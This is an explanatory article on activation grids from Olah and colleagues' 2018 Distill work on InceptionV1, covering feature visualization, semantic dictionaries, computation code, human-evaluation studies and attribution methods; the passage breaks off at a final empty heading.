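# Activation grids in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability"

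## What an activation grid shows

An activation grid is a picture of what an image-recognition neural network detects at each position of one photograph. Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues presented the technique in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill. Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They argue that researchers had mostly developed interpretability methods in isolation and would learn more by combining them in interactive displays. The activation grid is one of the simpler of these combinations.

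One example in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" starts from a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. The activation grid for one of the network's middle layers replaces the photograph with 14 rows of 14 small square tiles. Ears, snouts and legs appear in the tiles, roughly where the animals have them. A program generated each tile from random noise, rather than copying part of the photograph, by searching for the kind of pattern that would make the network respond as it did at that spot in the photograph.

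### The activation cube

An image classifier passes a photograph through a series of layers. The first holds the red, green and blue values of the pixels and the last holds a score for each class, so both are easy to interpret. The hidden layers do most of the computation, and their values are unlabeled.

Olah and colleagues use InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Szegedy and colleagues described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). It won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition, sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. *Summit* (2019), a later visualization project on the same network, reports a top-5 accuracy of 89.5%, meaning that the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring guesses for 89.5% of images. Nine of its layers have names running from mixed3a, near the input, to mixed5b, near the output. Olah and colleagues chose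 this network because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful to people. They did not know why, so grids from other networks may be less legible.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network: it runs the same feature detectors at every position of the image. Each detector is a channel. The output of a hidden layer for one photograph therefore fills a three-dimensional block of numbers, the activation cube, with horizontal position *x*, vertical position *y* and channel *z* as its axes. Each number is an activation, which measures how strongly one neuron fires. In InceptionV1 it is never negative, because the layers replace negative values with zero. The cube changes shape with depth, as the dimensions in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* show for a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels:

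| Layer | Positions | Channels | Activations in the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 = 784 | 256 | 200,704 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 = 196 | 528 | 103,488 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 = 49 | 832 | 40,768 |

There are three natural ways to divide a layer's cube of activations. A single number in the cube is the activation of one neuron, which is one detector at one position. The numbers for one channel form a flat sheet, which works as a heatmap of where in the photograph that channel's detector fired. The numbers at one position form a column called the activation vector, which lists how strongly every detector fired there. The activation grid uses these vectors, which have 528 entries each at layer mixed4d.

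### From numbers to pictures

A reader cannot interpret a column of 528 unlabelled numbers. In a Google post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) write that even an expert gets no help from learning that "neuron 538 fired a little bit". They wanted a display that would show a person that the floppy-ear detector had fired.

Feature visualization makes this possible. The procedure begins with an image of random noise and a chosen activation. The network is differentiable, so calculus gives, for every pixel at once, the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly. The program then shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. In its simplest form each step is

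*I* ← *I* + *η* ∇*a*(*I*)

where *I* is the image, *a*(*I*) the chosen activation, ∇*a*(*I*) its rate of change with respect to each pixel, and *η* a small step size. The target can be a single neuron or a whole channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 steps for most of their images. They also found that the bare procedure does not work well. It tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that excite the network strongly and never occur in real photographs. Among other remedies, they shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at every step, which favours patterns sturdy enough to survive such changes.

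Searching a collection of photographs for the ones that activate a channel most is easier than synthesising an image, but photographs also contain whatever happens to accompany the thing the channel detects. In *Inceptionism* (2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka synthesised images that one of their networks would classify as dumbbells, and the dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached. A photograph of a weightlifter could not have shown whether the network relied on the arm or only on the weight. The synthesised images suggested that it relied on the arm, because the arm appeared only as a result of the network's own response. Researchers still use the method. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller model that breaks a network's activations down into combinations of a few components.

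Olah and colleagues used the pictures of each channel to build what they call a semantic dictionary. For one position in the photograph, it pairs each neuron's activation with that neuron's picture and sorts the pairs from strongest activation to weakest. A reader who points at a spot on the puppy-and-kitten photograph sees a short row of pictures, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or a patch of fur, instead of a list of channel numbers.

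"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses images rather than words as labels because words lose information. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to respond to slightly different degrees of droop, different lengths and different surroundings. The label "floppy ear" would merge them. Some visual patterns are familiar but have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network might also learn distinctions that people do not make. For a network that processes sound, the paper suggests, the natural labels would be audio clips.

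Much current work explains features in words instead of pictures. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) assumes that a sequence of words can explain a feature, and describes an existing method in which a model receives the images that activate the feature most and writes the explanation. Words are easier than pictures to search and to compare across thousands of features. A reader who looks at a tile will usually think "ear" anyway, and Olah and colleagues use the phrase "floppy ear" throughout. But a picture lets the reader notice differences between two "ears" that the caption "ear" would leave out. This assumes that the picture is a fair guide to what the neuron detects, which *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) calls into question.

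### One picture for the whole vector

A semantic dictionary covers one position at a time and gives each neuron a separate picture. Showing every entry for every position of mixed4d would take more than 100,000 pictures. Showing only the strongest neuron at each position would be manageable, but it would discard the other 527 activations there, and neurons seldom work alone. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter et al., 2019) compares neurons to letters, which are the basis of English but show much less about what it can express than the words they commonly form.

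The activation grid therefore shows one picture for each position, synthesised for the whole activation vector there. The optimisation still starts from noise, but it now targets the mixture of channels that fired at that position, each in proportion to its activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already shown that mixtures can be visualised. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, for example, produced a black-and-white mosaic. They had also found that random mixtures often look interpretable, though less often than single neurons do. Since the possible mixtures are endless, an activation grid shows only those that one photograph produces. *Activation Grids*, the code notebook that accompanies the article, turns the puppy-and-kitten photograph into 196 activation vectors at mixed4d and makes a tile for each.

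Because a tile merges channels into one image, a tile that resembles a furry ear doesn't show how much came from an ear channel and how much from a fur channel. The semantic dictionary lists the channels separately, so it makes sense to use the grid to find an interesting position and the dictionary to see which channels contribute to it. Neuron groups, which combine channels and positions that fire together, are another way to address this problem.

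### Reading a grid

The most direct use of an activation grid is to compare positions within one layer. Neighbouring tiles with similar pictures mark a region where the network detected much the same thing, and an abrupt change marks a boundary, such as the one between ear and background. Tiles that do not fit the photograph, such as a snout where there is no animal, can also reveal mistakes, because the grid shows what the detectors responded to, whether or not it was there.

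A tile's place in the grid is only a rough guide to the part of the photograph behind it. Each mixed4d tile covers a square 16 pixels wide (224 divided by 14), but the neurons at that position draw on a larger patch that overlaps its neighbours' patches, and these patches grow with depth. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) lists the patch sizes for a different, simpler network, in which a neuron in the first layer covers 11 pixels across and one in the fifth convolutional layer covers 163, most of the width of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi also reconstructed images from only the central 5 by 5 positions of each layer, and found that the area with real influence was sometimes much smaller than the theoretical one. So a tile from a deep layer may reflect things well outside its own square, but the theoretical sizes can exaggerate how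 far.

Comparing grids of the same photograph from several layers shows how the network builds up its response. The tiles contain little more than edges at mixed3a, but complex shapes and parts of objects by mixed4d. Olah and Satyanarayan describe the sequence as running from simple combinations of edges, through rich textures and three-dimensional structure, to ears, snouts, heads and legs. Carter and colleagues found a similar progression when they pooled activations from a million images. Their pictures for mixed4c suggest eyes, leaves, water and other things that many classes share, while those for mixed5b, the last of the mixed layers, correspond more closely to the classes. For example, mixed4c has separate pictures for sand and water, which both count towards the class "sandbar", while mixed5b has a single picture that combines them. The grid also becomes coarser, from 784 tiles at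 mixed3a to 49 at mixed5a, so later layers show less precisely where things are in the photograph.

In a plain grid all the tiles are the same size, so they don't show how strongly the network responded at each position. The synthesized image depends on the proportions of the activation vector and hardly at all on its magnitude. Suppose three channels have activations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 at one position, and 20, 10 and 0 at another. The ratio is the same, so the image that best matches one vector also best matches the other, and the two tiles look alike even though the network responded a hundred times more strongly at the second position. A patch of blank wall that barely activates any detector can therefore get a tile as crisp as the one for the puppy's ear.

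Such weak positions are common. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, reports that most image positions in this network produce small activations, for example on backgrounds. Gorton was training sparse autoencoders on those activations and sampled strong positions more often to avoid wasting computing time on weak ones. An unscaled grid doesn't distinguish weak positions from strong ones, so a reader may spend most of their time studying faint responses.

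Olah and colleagues correct for this in a second version of the grid, where the area of each cell is proportional to the magnitude of its activation vector. In the made-up example, the first tile would have a hundredth of the area of the second and a tenth of its width. Cell sizes are best compared within a single layer, since vectors from different layers have different numbers of entries. The sizes measure only how strongly the network detected something. A separate set of methods, called attribution, addresses whether that detection counted for or against "Labrador retriever".

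### Where the grid came from

The idea goes back to at least 2015, when, according to the article's contribution notes, Alexander Mordvintsev built several interface prototypes that combined feature visualizations, activations and dimensionality reduction (squeezing many numbers into a few). He was also the first author of *Inceptionism*, the June 2015 post behind the "DeepDream" images. Chris Olah generalised the work in early 2017 and added attribution. Arvind Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces, with design help from Shan Carter, and Olah and Ian Johnson coined the term "semantic dictionaries". Katherine Ye and Ludwig Schubert are the other two authors. The article appeared on 6 March 2018, together with notebooks and Lucid, the software library that draws the pictures.

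The closest forerunner from outside this group is the work of Mahendran and Vedaldi, who asked how much of a photograph one can recover from a network's activations alone. They too started from noise, but they searched for an image *x* that minimises

‖Φ(*x*) − Φ₀‖² + *λR*(*x*)

where Φ₀ stands for the activations that the original photograph produced, Φ(*x*) for those that the new image produces, and *R*(*x*) for a penalty, weighted by *λ*, on images that do not look natural. From the convolutional layers they recovered recognisable, increasingly blurred versions of the photograph. From the later, fully connected layers they got jumbles of similar parts, sometimes with several copies of the object in different places. Their method usually takes a whole layer and returns one image, which makes it a good test of how much information the layer retains. The activation grid takes the layer apart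 position by position, and its tiles show which features fired at each one.

Carter and colleagues later extended the grid beyond a single photograph with activation atlases. To make an atlas, they took one activation vector from each of a million images, placed similar vectors near each other on a map, and synthesised a picture for the average vector in each small region. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies atlases to networks that classify tissue in medical images.

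## How to compute a grid and check its pictures

A program makes an activation grid by passing the photograph through the network once and then optimising the tiles, which takes most of the running time. *Activation Grids* contains two versions of the code. The first is short and easy to follow, and most of what the second adds fixes faults in the first.

### The simple version

The program first reads off the 196 activation vectors that the puppy-and-kitten photograph produces at mixed4d. For each vector *v* it creates a small image, 48 pixels square, and adjusts that image to maximise the dot product

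*h* · *v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*₅₂₈*v*₅₂₈

where *h* is the activation vector that the small image itself produces at mixed4d. A channel that fired strongly in the photograph has a large entry in *v*, so an image that excites this channel gains a lot. A channel that stayed silent has an entry of zero and makes no difference to the score.

The program optimises all 196 images together by maximising the sum of their dot products. After 1,024 steps, it trims two pixels from each edge of every image and puts the images back in their original order, which gives a picture 616 pixels wide.

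Neighbouring tiles made this way often clash. Very different images can produce nearly the same activation vector, so a snout facing left may score as well as one facing right, and two tiles from the same dog's face can show snouts facing opposite ways. The program can also run out of memory, because it sends every tile through the network at every step, which means 196 images at mixed4d and 784 at mixed3a.

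### Shared pictures and random draws

The second version makes the tiles more coherent by building them partly from common material. It first applies non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to the 196 vectors, which finds six combinations of channels that recur across the photograph and gives each position a weight for each combination. Every combination gets a shared image *S* and every position gets an image *U* of its own. The tile at position *i* is then

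*T*ᵢ = 0.7 *U*ᵢ + 0.5 (*g*ᵢ₁*S*₁ + *g*ᵢ₂*S*₂ + … + *g*ᵢ₆*S*₆)

where *g*ᵢ₁ to *g*ᵢ₆ are the weights, scaled so that the largest weight for each combination is 1. Two positions on the puppy's muzzle will have similar weights and so draw on the same shared images. If the snout in a shared image faces left, it tends to face left in both tiles.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already mixed shared and separate parameters in this way to align objects when they blended one neuron's picture into another's. The program also follows them in storing images as waves of different frequencies instead of as pixels. This doesn't change which images score best, but it changes the path the optimisation takes, and in practice it produces less of the fine, noisy patterning that spoils naive visualizations.

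To save memory, the program draws 64 positions at random at each step and sends only those tiles through the network. Over 1,024 steps it makes 65,536 draws, or about 334 for each of the 196 positions, compared with 1,024 updates per tile in the simple version. The shared images still change at practically every step, since almost any 64 positions will include some that use them.

Because the cells share images in the code, some of the similarity between them comes from the sharing and not directly from the network. The sharing influences each tile without determining it, since each tile "could optimize to any image", according to a comment in the code, and the weights come from the photograph's activations. But details such as pose and colour can spread from tile to tile through the shared images, so a row of snouts that all face left is weak evidence that the network registered the snout's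 direction. A reader can run the simple version on the same photograph and compare the results to see how much the sharing contributes.

### Matching the direction of a vector

Another weakness of the dot product is that an image can score well by activating one of the right channels very strongly and the others barely or not at all. Suppose a layer has only two channels, fur and ear, and the photograph produced the activation vector (3, 4) at some position. One candidate image produces (20, 0), and another produces (6, 8), which has the same proportions as the photograph's vector. The first image gets the higher score, 60 compared with 50.

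Carter and colleagues, in their later work on activation atlases, used an objective that gives more weight to the proportions:

(*h* · *v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)ⁿ

This is the dot product multiplied by the *n*th power of the cosine similarity, a number that equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. With *n* = 0 the formula reduces to the plain dot product, which is what the grid notebook uses. With *n* = 1 the order of the two candidates reverses:

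| Candidate's vector | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine similarity | Score with *n* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) | 60 | 0.6 | 36 |
| (6, 8) | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The cosine also discourages extra content. If an image activates a channel that was inactive in the photograph, the plain dot product *h* · *v* stays the same, but ‖*h*‖ grows, which lowers the new objective.

Carter and colleagues found that whitening can also improve the pictures, though they wrote that they did not yet fully understand why. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, partly because certain channels tend to fire together. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions.

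The notebook requires Lucid 0.3.8 and is written in the style of TensorFlow 1, so running it today means installing old software or rewriting the code. The method itself needs only a network whose gradients can be computed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) synthesised pictures for single channels in the intermediate layers of three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. The transformer's pictures were more abstract and diffuse, which suggests that its grids would be harder to read.

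### Do the pictures match how the network handles photographs?

A well-optimised tile excites the right channels at mixed4d, but it might activate different units in the earlier layers than the photograph did. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested an unmodified InceptionV1 for this kind of mismatch. They used units in the last layer because each represents a known class. For a class such as "cat", they synthesised a picture, fed it back into the network and recorded the activations in every layer. If the picture shows the features the network uses to recognise cats in photographs, it should activate much the same units as those photographs do.

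They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of activations from weakest to strongest. They then rescaled the result for each layer:

score = (*s*ᵥ − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

Here *s*ᵥ is the similarity between the synthesised picture and photographs of its class, *s*₁ is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and *s*₀ is the similarity between photographs of different classes. If the class is cats, a score of 1 means that the network processes the picture like another photograph of a cat, and a score of 0 means that it processes the picture like a photograph from a different class, such as pizza.

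The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features, much as a drawing of a cat has a different texture from a photo. But they object that the mismatch extends to middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects.

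This result does not carry over directly to activation grids. A mixed4d tile is optimized toward the photograph's activations at that layer, in the middle of the network, so it should resemble the photograph there. It is less certain that the tile resembles the photograph at earlier layers. The same test would work here, by feeding the tile to the network and comparing its activations at an earlier layer, such as mixed4a, with those from the corresponding part of the photograph.

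Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations display arbitrary pictures while barely changing its accuracy, which fell from 69.1% to 68.7% in one case.

They back up the experiments with a proof. Suppose a reader has pictures of the inputs that activate a unit most and least, knows the activations they produce, and wants to predict the unit's activation on a new image. Always guessing the midpoint between the two activations gives an error of at most half the range. The proof shows that no method of interpreting the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another possible unit that has the same two pictures but behaves very differently on other images. The pictures don't even guarantee that a reader can tell whether the activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Better guarantees require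 strong assumptions, for example that the unit's activation is a linear function of one variable.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the pictures mislead in practice. A unit whose picture shows a floppy ear may well respond to most floppy ears. Experiments are needed to test whether people can rely on that.

### What people can predict from the pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports two controlled experiments on InceptionV1, the first with 10 participants and the second with 23. In each trial, a participant looked at reference images for one channel and chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 82 ± 4% of the time with synthesised reference images and 92 ± 2% with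 photographs that strongly activated the channel, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

Neither familiarity with such networks nor choosing channels whose pictures looked especially clear made a significant difference. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65 ± 5% for synthesised images and 73 ± 4% for photographs. This condition is the closest to an activation grid, which also shows one picture at a time.

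The usual argument for synthesised images is that they separate what a channel responds to from what merely accompanies it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 crowd workers and two experts. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and placed a grey or coloured square on each. In one copy the square hid the area that mattered most to the channel's activation, and in the other it hid an area that mattered little. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. This should be easier for someone who knows that the channel responds to a dog's eye and not to its whole face.

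The crowd workers scored about 67% with synthesised references, 60% with no references, and 66% to 67% with photographs or other alternatives. The synthesised images helped a little, but they showed no advantage over photographs, even on a task designed to reveal one.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel extended the first kind of task to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than synthesised images for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The comparison may favour InceptionV1 somewhat, because researchers had developed the visualization method mostly on that network.

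These scores overstate how well people understand a channel, because participants often saw both the images that activate it most and the images that activate it least, and could sometimes answer by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the channel. People still scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, so the overstatement differs between networks. Elimination is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of photographs, though, because photographs also did better in the single-image condition of Borowski and colleagues, where participants saw no weakly activating images.

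The experiments on synthesised images tested individual channels, but a tile shows a mixture of hundreds, so the experiments don't measure the accuracy of activation grids. They are still a good reason to put photographs next to the tiles. For each position, a program could find the image patches with the most similar activation vectors and show a few of them.

### The original authors' defence

In 2018, Olah and colleagues asked whether neurons have a consistent meaning across images and whether the pictures show that meaning accurately. They gave several reasons for thinking that many of InceptionV1's neurons do have a consistent meaning. They had made the pictures without a model trained to generate realistic images, so whatever appeared in them was there because it made the neuron fire. They had also looked at photographs that activated the neurons to different degrees, and synthesised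 several deliberately different pictures for the same neuron.

*Feature Visualization* gives an example of why the additional checks matter. The first picture for one neuron in mixed4a contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the more varied pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had fur. Photographs, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, broadly confirmed that the neuron detected fur.

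Olah and colleagues also acknowledged that many neurons have no single clear meaning, such as those that respond to both cats and cars. They argued that a feature can be useful to think about even if it isn't a perfect detector, and that finding out when one misfires can be interesting.

This is a reasonable defence of visualizing neurons with care, but it applies less well to activation grids. A grid shows one picture per position, with no variations or photographs, so a reader could easily make the dog-head mistake on any tile. The causal argument also doesn't resolve the objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. It shows that the pattern in the picture makes the neuron fire, but the neuron may fire for other reasons when the network processes a photograph.

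Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm hypotheses about it, and always combining it with other methods. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had likewise written that feature visualization would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself.

### Newer ways to make the pictures

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described a spectrum of visualization methods. Those that place few constraints on the image tend to produce noise, while those that push hard for realism may add things unrelated to the neuron. Recent work has moved towards realism.

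*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with a comparison to real images. The program collects real images that strongly activate a neuron and adjusts the synthesised image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of the real images. This discourages the repeated eyes and textures common in older visualisations, since real images seldom contain them. The program also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the target neuron, to keep out irrelevant background such as the grass around an animal.

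They tested the pictures with CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text. CLIP's first guess was correct for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures of whole classes from a network called ResNet-50, compared with 6.7% for the 2017 method, 12.9% for MACO (a 2023 refinement), and 69.1% for real photographs. In a separate study, 58 people rated VITAL's pictures of inner neurons as closer than MACO's to the real images that activate those neurons.

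VITAL can visualize weighted combinations of neurons, so in principle it could make tiles for a grid. It takes two to three minutes per inner neuron. At that speed, making 196 tiles one after another would take six and a half to ten hours.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They argue that maximisation goes wrong because it searches for a single extreme image, which may look nothing like the images that normally activate a feature. Their method, EnergyDPS, instead aims to draw images with probability proportional to

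*p*(*x*) · exp(*β* *s*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is how likely the generator considers image *x*, *s*(*x*) is the feature's activation, and *β* sets how much the activation counts. They applied it to 100 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Human raters scored how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. Only four people took part, so this is a small study.

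EnergyDPS is slower than ordinary optimisation and needs more memory. It also lacks the property on which Olah and colleagues based their causal argument, because the generator adds its own information about what photographs look like. If a tile made this way showed a complete, realistic ear, the network might have responded to the ear, or only to fur, with the generator supplying the rest. Zhou and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a preference for natural-looking images can hide unnatural patterns that the network uses.

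## Adding attribution to the grid

A floppy ear in a tile means that ear detectors fired at that position in the photograph, but it doesn't show whether the ear affected the classification. The network might have recognised the Labrador from its snout, and the ear might even have counted against that answer. Attribution methods estimate such effects. Olah and colleagues laid these estimates over the grid to show both what the network detected at each position and which classes the detection supported.

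### The linear estimate

The effect they usually measure is on a logit, the network's raw score for a class. The attribution of a single neuron is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the logit rises as that activation rises. If a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 4, and each extra unit would add 0.5 to the Labrador logit, its attribution is 2. For a whole position at mixed4d, the program adds up these products over the 528 channels:

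attribution = *v* · *g* = *v*₁*g*₁ + *v*₂*g*₂ + … + *v*₅₂₈*g*₅₂₈

Here *v* is the activation vector at the position, and *g* is the gradient of the logit with respect to *v*, with one rate of change for each of the 528 channels. A channel with zero activation contributes nothing, however sensitive the logit is to it. A negative total means the detections at that position counted against the class.

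The formula assumes that each rate stays constant as the activation grows from zero to its actual value. This holds at mixed5b because, as Carter and colleagues point out, the logits are a linear function of that layer's activations. Three more mixed layers lie between mixed4d and the logits, and their neurons can switch on or off, so the rates for mixed4d can change and the formula gives only an approximation.

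### Cleaning up the gradient

Attribution to positions needs two corrections because of how InceptionV1 shrinks its activation cubes. The first is for max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation for each channel in a small window of neighbouring positions. The gradient then goes entirely to the position with that activation. Suppose a window holds activations of 9, 8 and 1, and a gradient of 1.8 arrives from the layer above. The first position receives all 1.8 and the second receives nothing, although its activation is almost as large. Olah and colleagues instead share the gradient in proportion to the activations, which gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

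The other problem is a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The pooling windows are three positions wide but advance two positions at a time, so along any row every second position falls into two windows and the rest fall into one. Positions in more windows tend to receive more gradient, regardless of what the photograph shows there. Olah and colleagues cancel out this pattern. Neither correction changes the network's output, but a programmer who adapted the first one for PyTorch, a newer software library, reported in a forum post titled *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient* that it was very slow and could run out of memory.

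It is debatable whether all of this pattern is noise. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the fine-grained variation in gradients to max pooling. The variation also appeared in an untrained network, so it comes at least partly from the architecture rather than from training. Filtering it out consistently improved attribution maps on two standard tests. The deletion test removes the pixels with the highest attribution first, and the class score should fall quickly if the map is good. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image, which should make the score rise quickly.

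Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, got a more mixed result for attribution to hidden layers. They removed a similar checkerboard, caused by convolutions that skip positions, by training smoother replacements for those convolutions. Insertion scores improved by 2.14% on average, but deletion scores were 11.8% worse. They explain that the original network may really depend on some pixels more than on their neighbours, in which case a smoother map hides real differences. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, also describe a trade-off between smoothness and faithfulness. It would therefore be a mistake to read much into small differences between adjacent tiles in a corrected map, though differences between larger regions, such as the puppy and the kitten, are safer to interpret.

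### From 1,000 scores to a coloured grid

The interface starts from the version of the grid in which stronger activation vectors get larger cells. For every position in each displayed layer, the program estimates the attribution to all 1,000 classes. At mixed4d, this produces 196 lists of 1,000 numbers. One backward pass gives the gradient of one logit at every position, so covering all the classes takes 1,000 passes. Because the estimate is linear, a program can also push one position's vector forward to get its effect on all 1,000 logits, so covering all the positions at mixed4d takes 196 passes.

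A reader can't take in 196,000 numbers, so the program uses dimensionality reduction to turn each list into a colour and lays that colour over the tile. Positions that support similar classes should get similar colours. In the puppy-and-kitten photograph, a reader might see one colour over the puppy and another over the kitten before knowing which classes the colours stand for. When the reader points at a tile, a legend lists the classes that the position supports most.

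Pointing at a tile also shows attribution between hidden layers. The calculation is much the same, except that the target is activity in another hidden layer rather than a logit. The interface masks the grids of the other layers according to how strongly they connect to the chosen position. A reader who finds a snout at mixed4d can look for the earlier textures and curves that contributed to it and the later positions it influenced.

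Attribution is usually displayed as a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected one class. Olah and colleagues object that pixels are a poor unit for explanation because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, its value changes with brightness and contrast, and it is far removed from an idea such as "Labrador". A saliency map also shows only one class at a time. With hidden-layer attribution, a reader can ask how much the floppy ear at a position affected the class, rather than the brown pixel there.

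Existing class activation mapping (CAM) methods also use hidden layers, but they project the result back onto the photograph. The reader sees a bright patch over the dog's head and has to guess what the network found there. Grad-CAM, a popular version, also calculates attribution differently. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), it averages the gradient over all positions, which gives each channel the same weight everywhere. This reduces noise, but if fur supports "Labrador" on the puppy and counts against it on the kitten, the average gradient for fur might be close to zero. Olah and colleagues keep a separate gradient for each position.

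### Attribution by channel

Spatial attribution adds up all the channels at a position, so it can't show which channels mattered. Channel attribution instead adds up the same products over all the positions for one channel, such as the floppy-ear detector, to estimate how much that channel contributed in total.

The attribution interface uses pictures from the semantic dictionary to represent the channels that contribute most. Pointing at a channel shows a heatmap of where it fired and the classes it supports. Clicking on it shows the lower-layer channels that contributed most to it and the higher-layer channels it supports most. In one example, Olah and colleagues filtered the channels of layer mixed4d by their attribution to two competing classes, so that readers could compare the evidence for each.

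Both kinds of sum can hide important effects. Suppose a layer has only two positions and two channels, with these contributions to the Labrador logit:

| | Ear channel | Fur channel | Sum by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Second position | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum by channel | 2 | −1 | 1 |

In a spatial map, the second position looks irrelevant because its two effects cancel. In a channel display, fur appears to count against "Labrador", although it supports the class at the second position. Neither display shows the largest contribution, the 3 from the ear channel at the first position.

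Olah and colleagues call both kinds of aggregation "extremely lossy". There are far too many neurons to avoid this loss by showing each one separately, and even the list of channels has a long tail of small contributors that would take hours to inspect. The paper uses neuron groups as a compromise between aggregating and showing every neuron.

### Can attribution be trusted?

Olah and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable. They also raised a more basic doubt that a network's output may come from interactions between its parts, in which case there may be no correct way to divide the credit among them.

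Suppose a score is the product of two activations, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, so it equals 6. If *a* rises from zero first, the score stays at zero until *b* rises, and *b* gets all the credit. If *b* rises first, *a* gets all the credit, so the attribution is path-dependent. The linear estimate multiplies each activation by the score's rate of change with respect to it at the end point, without following a path. This gives 6 to *a* and 6 to *b*, for a total of 12, twice the actual score.

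Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps change when a network's learned weights are replaced with random ones, as they should if the maps explain what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation, which was popular for its crisp images, failed the test. It behaved much like an edge detector and kept outlining the objects in the photograph. According to a table in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), multiplying the gradient by the input passed this test and a similar one with randomised training labels. This method applies the activation grid's arithmetic to pixels, so the result is mildly reassuring. However, passing only shows that a map depends on the trained network, and a bad explanation can also depend on it.

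Other results were less encouraging. As *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts, Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that various methods rated most important and retrained the network. Several methods did little better than a random ranking. Later researchers found that filling the removed pixels with a fixed value can distort such tests, so it is uncertain how badly the methods failed. Two other groups showed that imperceptible changes to a photograph can alter its saliency map. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They recommend attribution for triage and debugging, but consider it insufficient on its own to explain a network's internal computation.

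Olah and colleagues reply that path dependence isn't a concern between adjacent layers, because the relationship there is essentially linear. This is a strong argument, although the relationship isn't exactly linear, since each mixed layer contains smaller layers with their own switching neurons. Over longer distances, they rely on their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution from the input, and they conclude that path dependence does not dominate there. The article gives no measurements for this.

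Herdt and colleagues compared attribution at the input with attribution at hidden layers in four networks, using the insertion and deletion tests. A hidden layer gave the best score in six of the eight comparisons, and the scores fell when they randomised the weights. But the best-scoring methods were more elaborate than the linear estimate, and none of the networks was InceptionV1, so the results support using hidden layers more than they support the linear estimate. Olah and colleagues wrote that almost any other attribution technique could replace it.

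### Attribution between features today

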